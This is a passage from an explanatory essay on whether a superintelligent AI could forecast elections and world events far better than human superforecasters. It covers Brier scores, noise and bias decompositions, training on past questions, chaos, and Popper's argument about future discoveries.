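# Could a superintelligent AI forecast events far better than people, and does human judgement see what machines miss?

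## What is being asked, and how accuracy is measured

Judgmental forecasting means estimating the probabilities of future events, such as elections, wars and price movements, by gathering and weighing evidence case by case. Until recently only people did this. AI systems now do it too, and in September 2026 one became the first to win the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal public forecasting contest, according to a Hindustan Times report that month. There is now a practical reason to ask how well a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, could forecast. No such system is known to exist.

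Two claims get mixed up in this dispute. The headroom claim is that forecasts could be much more accurate than those of the best human forecasters. The human-access claim is that people can draw on things a machine cannot, such as bodily experience or a feel for other people. Someone might doubt that AI will ever forecast much better than people either because they reject the headroom claim or because they accept the human-access claim.

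Narayanan and Kapoor, the best-known sceptics about how much AI can improve on human forecasts, don't appeal to any special human faculty. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They argue that a great deal of unavoidable randomness limits how accurate such forecasts can be, and that human performance is already "essentially near that limit". They also doubt that "superintelligence" is a useful concept. In reply, the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* holds that AI will enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years and become capable enough to make such limits irrelevant. But that argument doesn't establish how random elections are, and greater capability can't remove any error that is unavoidable.

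Either claim can be true without the other, and both can be true together. Suppose a canvasser has spent a month on doorsteps before an election in a small country. If polls, local news and economic records are together almost enough to predict the result, but no person can read enough of them, then a machine could forecast far better than people and the canvasser would have nothing to add. If the result instead depends on chance events in the last two days, the canvasser may still have learned something real that no machine has, but it moves the best probability only from 70% to 72%, and nobody can do much better than that. It is also possible that the machine forecasts better than every person and improves further when it uses the canvasser's opinion, so a machine could win every contest without refuting the human-access claim.

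The canvasser may have private information, such as the fact that the party's local organiser has quit, which she can type into the machine. She may also have tacit knowledge, such as a sense of the mood that she can act on but cannot fully put into words, and this is much harder to hand over. Only tacit knowledge supports the strong form of the human-access claim, that the machine lacks something even after people have told it everything they can.

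### Questions, horizons and forecasters

A forecast question is a question about the future with a deadline and wording precise enough that everyone can agree on the answer afterwards. A typical example from 2011 is whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's leader, by resignation, lost vote or any other route, before 1 January 2012. The forecast horizon is the time between a forecast and the event it is about. Forecast questions are a cleaner test of AI than most exams because nobody knows the answers yet, as Dan Gardner points out in *The Future Belongs To Four-Year-Olds*, so a system cannot have memorised them.

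An AI forecaster uses a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, to research a question and assign probabilities to its possible outcomes. It reads news and data much as a person would, but faster and more widely. Some developers combine models from several companies, have them investigate different parts of a question, and let them debate the answer.

The usual human benchmark is the superforecaster, a person with a record of forecasting far better than most others in scored tournaments. The term comes from the Good Judgment Project, which the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers created with colleagues. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence community, paid five university teams to compete at forecasting world events. The Good Judgment Project won every year and collected over a million forecasts on more than 500 events, according to *Improving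 the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019). After the first year, the project placed its 60 top performers, roughly the best 2%, in five teams of twelve (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*). *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015) reports that their accuracy held up two years in a row instead of sliding back toward the average, as it should have if luck had put them at the top.

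It is hard to say how much of this is individual talent. The chosen forecasters worked alongside other excellent forecasters, and they worked harder, making 7.8 predictions per question compared with about 1.6 for members of regular teams. "The best humans" can also mean a group. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that recent studies measure superforecaster performance by the pooled predictions of several experts, which are usually more accurate than those of any one expert. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is mainly about teams of trained people using simple automated tools.

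### The Brier score

The standard measure of accuracy is the Brier score. It is the average, over all questions, of the squared difference between the probability a forecaster stated and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who is certain and right on every question scores 0, one who is certain and wrong on every question scores 1, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

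Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening and a forecaster says 70%. Nine times in ten the event happens, and her score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. One time in ten it doesn't, and her score is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. Her expected score is

0.9 × 0.09 + 0.1 × 0.49 = 0.13.

A rival who says 90%, which is the best anyone can say here, still expects 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. So 0.09 of the first forecaster's 0.13 is irreducible, and only the remaining 0.04 is her own error. That 0.04 is exactly the square of the gap between 0.9 and 0.7. The same split works for any chance p and any forecast f:

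expected score = p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

No forecaster can reduce the first term, because it doesn't depend on the forecast. The second term is zero only when f equals p, so a forecaster does best by stating what she believes. This term shrinks quickly as f approaches p. Had she said 85%, it would have been 0.0025, much smaller than the first term's 0.09.

Published scores use different scales, which causes confusion. Mellers and colleagues (2014) used the original version, which adds the squared errors for "happens" and "does not happen" and so runs from 0 to 2. Their scores need to be halved to compare them with the ones above. The 2019 chapter gives the same two-part sum but reports half its value. ForecastBench, a running test of AI forecasters, uses another scale. Epoch AI, a research organisation that republishes its results, describes a difficulty-adjusted index from 0% to 100%, where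 higher is better and 50% is equivalent to an uninformed guess.

### Calibration and resolution

A good Brier score depends on two skills, calibration and resolution. Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. About 30% of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster calls 30% likely should happen. Resolution is the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

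Calibration alone is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, as an example from the statistician Philip Dawid's *On Individual Risk* (2014) shows. Suppose it rains on half of all days. One forecaster ignores all evidence and says 50% every evening. Another has a crystal ball, says 100% or 0%, and is always right. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.25 and 0, and the difference is entirely due to resolution. The first forecaster is only repeating the base rate, which is how often events of this kind have happened in the past.

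The Brier score equals the calibration error, minus the resolution, plus a term for how variable the events are, which depends on the questions and not on the forecaster. When Mellers and colleagues calculated these components for the tournament, superforecasters did better than the other groups on both calibration and resolution, and much of their advantage came from resolution. Ordinary participants were also fairly well calibrated, except at the extreme. When they said 100% early in a question's life, they were right only about 70% of the time.

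Accuracy in the tournament also depended strongly on horizon. In the second year, on questions that stayed open for at least a month, untrained people working alone averaged 0.23 in the first week and 0.13 in the last (halved to the 0–1 scale). Superforecasters averaged about 0.125 in the first week and 0.035 in the last, so they were about as accurate at the start of a question as the untrained people were at the end. The gap is large, though the comparison is a bit rough because forecasters picked their own questions.

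### Why there is no single "true probability"

The worked example assumed that the event had a 90% chance, but real events don't come with a stated probability. Dawid considers the risk that a man called Sam will die within twelve months. An insurer could look up the death rate among men of Sam's age, then among those who also smoke, then among those who also drink and exercise as he does. Each group gives a different figure, and if the insurer keeps adding details, the group will eventually contain only Sam. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) separates a practical version, about which group to choose, from a metaphysical one, which is a problem only for people who think each event has a unique true probability.

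Dawid thinks an event has no true probability independent of what the forecaster knows. Quantum effects aside, even the 50% for a coin toss would become 0% or 100% for someone who knew enough about the thumb, the coin and the air. He instead treats probability as relative to a body of information. Suppose two weather forecasters have the same information, and we check their calibration on every set of days that this information can pick out, such as all Tuesdays after two wet days. If both pass every check, their forecasts must agree in the long run. So there is a right answer given the information, though only in the long run, and it changes with better information. No method can guarantee finding it.

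The same applies to irreducible error, which is best defined as the error that would remain for the best possible forecaster with the information obtainable at the time. In the earlier example, the event had a 90% chance and the lowest expected score was 0.09. If a new source of data shows that four-fifths of such events have a 98% chance and one-fifth have a 58% chance, the average is still 90%, but a forecaster with the new data can expect a score of about 0.064.

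Machine learning researchers have encountered the same issue. They call randomness in the events themselves aleatoric uncertainty and lack of knowledge epistemic uncertainty, and they usually describe only the epistemic kind as reducible. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) shows that this distinction depends on which features a system measures. Two classes of objects can overlap heavily when the system measures one feature but separate cleanly when it also measures a second.

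Young (2026) proves this point in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. In his example, a forecaster can get data about a hidden coin from two places, one that shows only random noise unrelated to the coin and another that shows the coin itself. If she must predict what the second place will show using only records from the first, her forecast stays at 50% however many records she collects, though a single look at the second would give her the answer. Young concludes that nobody can call an uncertainty reducible or irreducible without specifying what data one can obtain.

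Something similar happened in 1962, when the United States flew no U-2 spy planes over Cuba for 38 days. Lawfare's *Myth of the AI Oracle* recounts that CIA analysts, lacking photographs, wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union had placed no offensive missiles there, because it had never done such a thing before. More information about past Soviet conduct would hardly have helped them, but a flight might have.

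Headroom is the gap between the accuracy of the best humans and the best accuracy attainable. A machine could close it by making better use of the information people already have, or by obtaining information they don't collect. The size of the gap is unknown, as Mellers and colleagues noted in 2014, and they added that some of their questions almost certainly contained inherent uncertainty. Their example was a question about whether a clash involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started near the base rate of 20% and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams did worse on this question than untrained individuals. It is hard to imagine anything forecasters could have read in September that would have revealed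 the stabbing, though a better estimate of how often coast guard boardings turn violent might have kept them from lowering their probabilities so far.

### What "far more accurate" could mean

People who agree on all of the above can still talk past each other, because "far more accurate" has at least four meanings.

"Far better" could mean winning nearly every contest, but a machine could beat every human in a long enough tournament and still be barely more useful. If independent events each have a 90% chance of happening, a forecaster who always says 90% will beat one who always says 85% only about two times in three over 20 questions. Over 1,000 questions she will win about 99 times in 100, even though her expected advantage is still just 0.0025 per question.

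"Far better" could mean removing much of the error that remains, but the size of the improvement depends on whether one counts all of the error or only the avoidable part. Compared with the person who says 70%, a perfect forecaster removes all of the avoidable error but only 31% of the total score. Compared with the person who says 85%, she removes less than 3% of the total. Narayanan and Kapoor in effect believe that trained humans forecasting geopolitics are already like the person who says 85%, though they admit it is unclear how much their prediction should allow for minor human failings such as poor calibration.

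A third meaning is keeping the same accuracy over a longer horizon. Superforecasters already have this advantage over other people. The Hindustan Times cites research in which they could tell what would happen from what would not at 300 days as reliably as regular forecasters could at 60. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes a finding that superforecasters were more accurate at 300 days than regular forecasters were at 100. The two findings are compatible, since forecasts get worse as the horizon lengthens. A superintelligence with a similar lead over superforecasters would forecast two or three years ahead about as accurately as they forecast several months ahead, provided that the information exists that early.

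Finally, it could mean answering questions that nobody can answer now, on which even the best human forecasters do no better than the base rate. One example might be which governments will fall in the 2040s. This is the most ambitious meaning and the slowest to check. The Metaculus Cup has a horizon of about four months, and competent AI forecasters have not existed long enough for anyone to score them over years.

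## Why a machine might forecast far better than people

The argument for large gains needs four premises:

- People make forecasting errors that the events don't force on them.
- A machine could avoid most of these errors.
- A machine could also learn more from the evidence than people do, or find evidence they miss.
- Together, these improvements would remove a large part of the total error.

There is good evidence that people make avoidable errors, and decent evidence that a machine could avoid many of them. It is much harder to estimate how much error would remain.

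### Bias, information and noise

*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) divides forecasting skill into three parts. Bias is error in a consistent direction, such as always expecting too much change. Information is how much the forecaster has learned that is relevant to the outcome. Noise is variation in her forecasts that is unrelated to the outcome.

They illustrate this by tossing a fair coin twice and asking whether both tosses land heads. A forecaster who has seen neither toss says 25%, and by the formula in the previous section her expected Brier score is 0.1875. If she sees the first toss, she says 0% after tails and 50% after heads, and her expected score falls to 0.125. If she instead mistakes a toss of an unrelated coin for the first toss, which is an example of noise, her forecasts still jump between 0% and 50%, but her expected score is 0.25, worse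 than if she had seen nothing. A biased forecaster who thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time, and so always says 36%, has an expected score of about 0.20.

For real events, the model adds up every signal that bears on the outcome, including signals that don't exist yet, into one variable Z*. The event happens if Z* is above zero. The forecaster's own reading of the signals is another variable, Z. Then

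bias = E[Z] − E[Z*]

information = Cov(Z, Z*)

noise = Var(Z) − Cov(Z, Z*).

Z* has a variance of 1, so information runs from 0 to 1. A forecaster with an information level of 1 and no bias or noise would know the future. We can separate bias from noise when many forecasters answer many questions, but not in a single forecast.

Satopää and colleagues fitted the model to Good Judgment Project forecasts made 30 days before the outcome was settled. These are their estimates for three groups on the same 140 questions:

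| Group | Bias | Information | Noise | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.36 | 0.32 | 1.02 | 0.19 |
| Trained teams | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.14 |
| Superforecasters | −0.09 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

In the model, superforecasters' lower noise takes 16.9% off the trained teams' expected score, their lower bias takes off 10.0%, and their better information takes off 6.4%. So about half of their advantage over trained teams comes from lower noise, 30% from lower bias and less than 20% from better information. The bias share is the least certain, because the data give only a 73% probability that superforecasters were less biased than trained teams, while the differences in noise and information are close to certain.

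This result surprised the researchers, who had expected training to work by reducing biases and elite teams to work partly by finding more signals (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023, *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*). Satopää and colleagues conclude that discipline may matter more than creativity. That is a reason for optimism about machine forecasting, since discipline is easier to automate than insight. But their statistical model also treats overconfidence as noise, because an overconfident forecaster's probabilities vary too widely. An AI system could be overconfident on every question, and running it again wouldn't correct that.

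### What the differences between people imply

Superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as well as regular forecasters did 60 days ahead, so regular forecasters were far from the limit. A machine might have more of the traits behind this difference. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) found that the best forecasters were better at inductive reasoning and spotting patterns, more open-minded, and more knowledgeable about geopolitics, and that they treated forecasting as a skill that needs practice. If having somewhat more of these traits adds months of foresight, having vastly more might add years.

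The problem with this extrapolation is that noise can only be removed once, and superforecasters already have about a quarter as much of it as untrained individuals. Putting their estimates back into the model gives an expected score of about 0.13. Removing all their remaining noise and bias, while leaving their information unchanged, lowers it only to about 0.10. On these figures, roughly three quarters of their remaining error comes from information they lack. The calculation is rough, because the model's 0.13 is well above the 0.08 they actually scored. Still, it suggests that a machine can't get far ahead of superforecasters just by having less noise and bias.

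Satopää and colleagues say that eliminating noise would cut the weaker groups' error by about half. They get this figure by averaging over every order in which one could remove bias, remove noise and supply perfect information. In some of those orders, the forecaster already has perfect information before noise is removed. Noise does more damage to that forecaster, who would otherwise be certain and right. Removing noise from a forecaster who knows only what people know now would therefore reduce error by less.

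Some of the missing information was in documents nobody opened, some was in people's heads, and some didn't exist 30 days before the event. The model doesn't distinguish between these kinds, and only the first is readily available to a machine that reads more.

### Reading, averaging and consistency

The machine's most obvious advantage is reading speed. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a trial in which an AI forecaster from the company FutureSearch estimated the chance that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. It gave 7%, citing 212 sources, in five minutes and at a cost of $8. A rival company's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%, depending on how the question was read. The trial shows that a machine can produce a similar answer much more cheaply, but it doesn't show that the machine's answer is better. Nobody can check the answer until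 2040, and forecasters who have read much the same material may agree and all be wrong.

Speed should still help accuracy where people run out of time. Mellers and colleagues report in their 2019 chapter that how often forecasters updated their beliefs was the strongest behavioural predictor of their accuracy in the Good Judgment Project. This is probably partly because keen forecasters update more and also do everything else better, but a machine could redo every forecast whenever the news changed. It could also follow several lines of research at once, as Kaj Sotala argues in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016). His example is a question about whether investigators would find polonium in Yasser Arafat's remains. One superforecaster first checked whether polonium would still be detectable after so many years, then considered who could have put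 it there, including Israel, Arafat's Palestinian enemies, and someone contaminating the body after his death to frame Israel. A person has to work through these one by one. Human teams can split the work, but each member has to read much of the same background, and they can share what they learn only as fast as they can write and read.

A machine can also make the same forecast hundreds of times and average the results. If each run's error has variance σ² and the errors of any two runs have correlation ρ, the average of n runs has error variance

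σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

Copies of one model that read the same articles will share many of their mistakes, so averaging their forecasts soon stops helping. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten forecasts reduces the error variance to 55% of a single forecast's, and averaging a million can't reduce it below 50%.

*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, by Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, found much the same for human crowds. Simple averaging worked almost entirely by reducing noise, while prediction markets and more complex statistical methods also reduced bias and extracted more information. Combining forecasts can add information when the forecasters know different things. If several people each say 70% for different good reasons, the right answer may be nearer 90%, because each is missing the others' reasons. According to Mellers and colleagues, the Good Judgment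 Project pushed its crowd averages towards 0% or 100% for this reason, but found no need to do so for teams of superforecasters, who had already shared what they knew. A developer would have to give many runs different evidence for combining them to do more than reduce noise.

Consistency across related questions is a smaller advantage. Suppose a forecaster gives one party a 60% chance of winning a two-party election and, in answer to a separate question, gives the other party 50%. Changing these to 55% and 45% lowers the sum of her two Brier scores by 0.005 whichever party wins. A machine could make such corrections across thousands of questions, and each would be guaranteed to improve the forecasts, but usually only slightly. They also can't help if her probabilities add up to 100% but are wrong, for example if she gives the parties 95% and 5% when the second is the real favourite.

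### Practice on past questions

People get very little practice at forecasting. The Good Judgment Project asked about 500 questions in four years, and an intelligence analyst may never learn whether a given judgement was right. Sotala cites research by the psychologist James Shanteau in which weather forecasters, who face the same task every day and soon see the result, developed real expertise while intelligence analysts did not. A machine could practise on many thousands of past questions in a few days. Developers call this training on outcomes, and it works roughly like this:

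1. They collect questions whose answers became known only after the model's original training data ended.
2. They pick a date before each answer was known and give the model the question with news articles published up to that date.
3. The model writes out its reasoning and a probability, usually several times.
4. They score each attempt against what happened.
5. They adjust the model so that reasoning like the better-scoring attempts becomes more likely, and repeat with more questions.

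Turtel and colleagues (2025) used a version of this in *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*. They had two fairly small models produce pairs of forecasts, ranked each pair by closeness to the outcome, and trained the models to produce forecasts more like the closer one. This brought the small models up to about the level of GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024. Control models trained on randomised rankings did worse, which shows that the models had learned something from the outcomes.

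The method needs many questions because single outcomes can mislead. If an event has a 20% chance and happens anyway, a foolish forecast of 90% scores 0.01 and the correct forecast of 20% scores 0.64, where lower is better. Training on that question alone would reward the foolish forecast, but over many questions better reasoning gets a better average score.

Leaked information is a worse problem, because adding more questions doesn't fix it. Suppose a question asks whether a minister will resign by 30 June, and the model should know only what was public on 1 May. A biography posted in April but edited in July may describe her as "the former minister". The model may also have read about the resignation in its original training data, if that data runs later than the developers believe. Even the choice of questions can give the answer away, since someone writing questions afterwards is more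 likely to ask about a minister who did resign. In a test, leaks like these make a model look better than it is. In training, they teach it to look for traces of the answer, which is useless when the event is still in the future.

Avoiding leaks also limits how far ahead a model can practise forecasting. To practise three-year forecasts without leaks, a model must have no training data from the last three years or more, so developers have to use an old model or train a new one on old data. They have plenty of leak-free questions for one-month forecasts but very few for ten-year forecasts. This kind of practice is therefore most likely to help with short-range forecasts, which superforecasters are already good at.

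It is also unclear how much a forecaster can learn about geopolitics from practice. Mellers and colleagues point out that nobody can observe thousands of versions of the Syrian civil war. Other civil wars are fewer and more varied than the patients a psychiatrist might learn from. A model might still learn lessons that apply across wars, such as how much weight to give an official denial or how often negotiators miss a deadline.

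### Larger simulations and subtler patterns

Sotala argues that a machine could do much more than use good forecasters' methods and make fewer mistakes. His argument has two parts, one about mental simulation and one about pattern recognition.

People imagining how a situation will unfold usually handle about three causal factors and six steps, according to research by the psychologist Gary Klein that Sotala cites. One economist predicted Poland's move to a market economy fairly well using only inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange. Unemployment rose more slowly than he expected, probably because the government closed unproductive plants less ruthlessly than it had promised. If he had written out his model, he could have added the government's caution as a fourth factor and kept it for later forecasts. Computer simulations can already handle thousands of variables, and Sotala thinks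 an advanced AI could build such simulations for almost any question and correct them as results came in.

He doesn't think a machine would need vastly more variables to forecast much better. He reasons that superforecasters probably didn't consider many more factors than other people, yet could see much further ahead, so a modestly larger simulation might be much more accurate. The later bias, information and noise results weaken this step. If half of the superforecasters' advantage comes from steadier judgement, their record is weak evidence of what larger simulations would add. A larger simulation can also be worse, because every extra variable adds its own error, which is hard to correct with few past cases.

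As an example of pattern recognition, Sotala cites programs that judged people's personalities from their Facebook likes slightly more accurately than the people's friends did. He also cites weather forecasting, which was mostly guesswork until meteorologists had a good theory of the atmosphere. A subject may look unpredictable only because people's methods are poor. This is the best reason not to treat today's human performance as a limit. But the researchers in both examples had many similar cases to learn from, which forecasters of wars and changes of government often lack.

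### Yudkowsky's stronger claims

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argues that human scientists use only a small fraction of what their observations could tell them. In his story "That Alien Message" (2008), people much cleverer than us receive a slow message from outside their universe. They have years to study each piece of it, and they work out a great deal about the senders' world from very little data. Yudkowsky suggests that a superintelligence watching webcam footage of a falling apple would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame.

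That may well be true of physics, where the same few laws apply in every frame. But an election depends on millions of voters, each with a separate history, and on things that haven't happened yet. Three frames of a polling station might be enough to work out how light behaves, but they contain very little about how people in the next town will vote. A machine could also list the right theory among the possibilities without knowing nearly enough to give it a high probability.

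Yudkowsky has also proposed a standard for forecasts that he calls epistemic efficiency. A machine is efficient relative to a person if she can't predict which way its estimates are wrong. Similarly, the price of a heavily traded share is often wrong, but most investors can't tell whether it is too high or too low. If a superintelligence gave a party a 40% chance of winning, someone who thought that was too low would have no good reason to trust her own view over the machine's.

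This claim is weaker than it appears, because a forecaster can be efficient without being accurate. A machine that assigns 50% to heads on every fair coin toss is efficient relative to everyone who hasn't seen the coin land, yet its Brier score is 0.25. Efficiency also depends on what the person judging the forecast knows. A canvasser who knows that the local organiser has quit can predict the direction of the machine's error until she tells it. If no person can correct the machine, the human-access claim fails, but the machine might reach that point by being only very slightly better than superforecasters.

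### More thought and missing data

The main reply to these arguments is that more thought can't replace missing data. Sotala quotes the machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who says that beyond some point in the future, uncertainty is so great that "Further computational power doesn't help you". In some systems, such as the weather, small errors in the starting measurements also grow quickly.

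Sotala answers that a limit on prediction doesn't mean that people are close to it. That is correct, but it doesn't mean that they are far from it either, and his examples don't show which is true of elections and wars. His argument is stronger if the machine can also gather evidence. It could read local newspapers in every language, combine satellite images with shipping records, or ask people questions to get information that no forecasting team has now. Thinking harder about existing evidence can improve a forecast only up to a fixed limit. In the example of the two coin tosses, nobody who has seen only the first toss can get an expected score below 0.125, however clever they are. To do better, they would have to see the second toss, which may not have happened when the forecast is due.

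## Limits that bind every forecaster

Even a forecaster who reasoned perfectly and could gather any evidence she liked would face some uncertainty. Tiny measurement errors can grow until they make a prediction useless, people can make discoveries that nobody foresaw, and a forecast can change the event it is about. These limits rule out less forecasting than people often claim.

### Small errors that grow

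A system is chaotic if tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially. A forecaster whose first measurement is off by ε₀ will, after a time t, be off by

ε(t) = ε₀e^(λt),

where λ is the rate at which the system amplifies errors. Her forecast becomes useless once the error reaches some size Δ, which happens at time

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/ε₀).

The forecast horizon grows with the logarithm of measurement precision, so each tenfold improvement in precision extends it by the same amount, 2.3/λ, however good the forecaster's instruments already are. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) describes this as logarithmic returns.

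Jeffrey Heninger works through an example for AI Impacts, using a simplified game of pinball. A ball bounces without friction between three round disks, each with a radius R of 2 cm, and the gaps between them are L = 5 cm wide. Suppose two balls travel side by side, a tiny distance d apart, and hit the same disk. Because the disk is curved, they meet its surface at angles that differ by at least d/R. Bouncing doubles that difference, so their new directions are at least 2d/R apart, and by the time they reach the next disk the distance between them is at least

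d × 2L/R = 5d.

Each bounce multiplies the error by at least five. After 12 bounces, an error the width of an atom (10⁻¹⁰ m) has grown at least 244 million times, to 2.4 cm or more. This is larger than the radius of a disk, so the forecaster can no longer tell whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it.

The same formula gives the longest possible horizon for other starting errors:

| Error at the start | Bounces before the error reaches 2 cm |
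|---|---|
| 0.1 mm | 3.3 |
| 0.001 mm | 6.2 |
| Width of an atom | 11.9 |
| A thousandth of an atom's width | 16.2 |

Improving the precision from an atom's width to a thousandth of that adds only about four bounces. Heninger thinks such precision is impossible even in theory, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle limits how precisely a ball can have both a position and a speed. That seems too strict for such a heavy object. For an 80-gram steel ball moving at a metre per second, a rough calculation puts the quantum limit near 10⁻¹⁷ m, ten million times smaller than an atom. But even that precision would add only ten bounces, so his argument still holds.

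The table also shows that a logarithmic limit can leave a lot of room for better forecasts. Someone who measures to 0.1 mm can foresee three bounces, or nearly four times as many if they measure to an atom's width. In a chaotic system, better measurement brings smaller and smaller proportional gains in the horizon, but we can't infer from chaos alone how far along that curve we are.

The Lyapunov time measures how fast errors grow in a chaotic system. It is roughly how long an error takes to nearly triple. Heninger and Johnson's *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023) puts it at typically less than a second for chaotic activity in neurons, but probably at least 100,000 years for the slow churning of rock in the Earth's mantle. Both may be chaotic, but chaos in the mantle makes no difference to any forecast people care about. Nobody knows the Lyapunov time for political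 or economic systems, such as a coalition government or a civil war, or whether they are chaotic in the technical sense at all. Heninger and Johnson accept that chaos is much harder to prove in messy systems than in textbook examples.

### What chaos leaves predictable

Averages are often predictable even when individual outcomes aren't. Nobody can work out which side of the table a ball will leave after 20 bounces. But if 10,000 balls each have an even chance of leaving on the left, the share that do will almost always be between 48% and 52%. Similarly, an election forecaster needs to predict the total, not each person's vote.

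This works only as long as the individual errors cancel. A scandal two days before the election may push a million voters the same way, and then their number doesn't help her. Heninger and Johnson also describe chaotic systems whose averages drift unpredictably, and others that can settle into one of several different patterns depending on how they start. A country that could either resolve a crisis or go to war might be of the second kind. They think a superintelligence could find regularities in such systems that people have missed, but couldn't recover the details that chaos has wiped out.

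Chaos reduces the benefit of each extra bit of intelligence, but not necessarily to zero. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman make a version of the argument that superior intelligence is of little use for long-term goals. They hold that detailed prediction matters for short-term goals, while long-term success depends more on rules of thumb. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts finds this only partly convincing, because the data could just mean that chief executives also need charisma, and because finding good rules of thumb is itself difficult.

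People can also choose a good plan without predicting everything. Heninger points out that professional pinball players don't try to calculate chaotic bounces. They catch the ball on a flipper and aim it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers. They need to know that the ramp is reliable, but not how the ball would have bounced among the disks.

An agent that can intervene needs even less foresight. Suppose a player could use a magnet after every bounce to return the ball to within 0.1 mm of its intended path. The error would grow to about 0.5 mm before each correction, so she could keep the ball on course indefinitely. Without the magnet, she would lose track of it after three or four bounces. She would have to keep making corrections, though. AI Impacts makes the same point about cloud seeding, which could steer the weather only with daily adjustments.

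This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that chaos would make a superintelligence ineffective, but it doesn't raise the limit on forecasting. A central bank can predict its own interest rate because it sets the rate, not because it forecasts well. In a forecasting contest, forecasters usually can't influence the outcome, so the logarithmic limit applies in full.

### Discoveries nobody has made yet

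The philosopher Karl Popper thought he could show by logic alone that nobody can predict the course of history. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out the argument, which begins like this:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
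3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper supports the second step by saying that "we cannot know today what we shall only know tomorrow". Someone who could predict a new theory in full detail would already have the theory, so it wouldn't be a future discovery. McDonough illustrates the conclusion with Thomas Malthus, who predicted that population growth would soon lead to mass starvation. Malthus used the best science of his day, but he couldn't have known what people would later learn about growing food and limiting births.

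Popper was arguing against what he called historicism, the belief that history follows laws that let us predict its later stages, as in Marx's claim that capitalism must give way to socialism. He said his argument still allows some social predictions, such as an economist's prediction that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. McDonough gives the example of forecasting growth over the next year after a specific tax cut.

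Popper's logic is weaker than he believed. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that he has only defined future knowledge as knowledge we don't have now. It compares him to a professor who tells his class that they won't know some of the answers in an exam, because nobody can know the answer to a question they don't know the answer to. That is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. The essay agrees that future discoveries will probably change history in ways we don't expect, but we believe this because it has happened often before, which is evidence from experience rather than a proof.

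Even if we accept the second step, it only rules out knowing the content of a discovery in advance. People can still predict that a discovery will happen, roughly when, or how likely it is. According to Mises Wire, some people around 1900 predicted television without knowing how to build one. A forecaster can likewise give a 60% chance that regulators will approve a vaccine for some disease by 2035 without knowing its formula. She might base this on how often similar vaccines succeeded after reaching the same stage of testing.

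Unknown discoveries then enter a forecast as one more source of uncertainty. Suppose a latter-day Malthus thinks a region has an 80% chance of famine if farming methods stay the same, but only 10% if there is a breakthrough. He gives the breakthrough a 30% chance. His forecast of famine should be

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59.

If the forecaster's figures are right, his expected Brier score is 0.59 × 0.41, or about 0.24. If he knew whether the breakthrough was coming, it would be about 0.14. Not knowing worsens his score by about 0.10, which is a lot, but he can still make a well-calibrated forecast. He has a harder problem if something nobody has thought of prevents the famine, because it won't be on his list.

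Popper's argument matters more for longer-range forecasts. New science rarely determines whether a minister will resign by June, but it could easily determine what the world economy looks like in the 2040s. The argument is therefore most relevant to the most ambitious hopes for machine forecasting and almost irrelevant to the contests that forecasters enter now.

A forecaster can't predict her own discoveries in detail, because to do so she would have to have made them already. She can sometimes predict other people's. A chemistry teacher can predict in detail what her pupils will learn next year, because she already knows it. A superintelligence far ahead of human scientists might likewise be able to predict what they would find over the next decade, but it couldn't predict its own later discoveries or those of an equally advanced rival. If machines were making most of the important discoveries,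 history might become harder to predict even for them.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

McDonough also notes that capitalists could read Marx's books, learn how capitalism was supposed to fail, and change their practices to prevent a revolution. If they did, his prediction was self-defeating, meaning that it helped to make itself false. A self-fulfilling prediction helps to make itself true, as when a rumour that a bank will fail leads customers to withdraw so much money that the bank fails.

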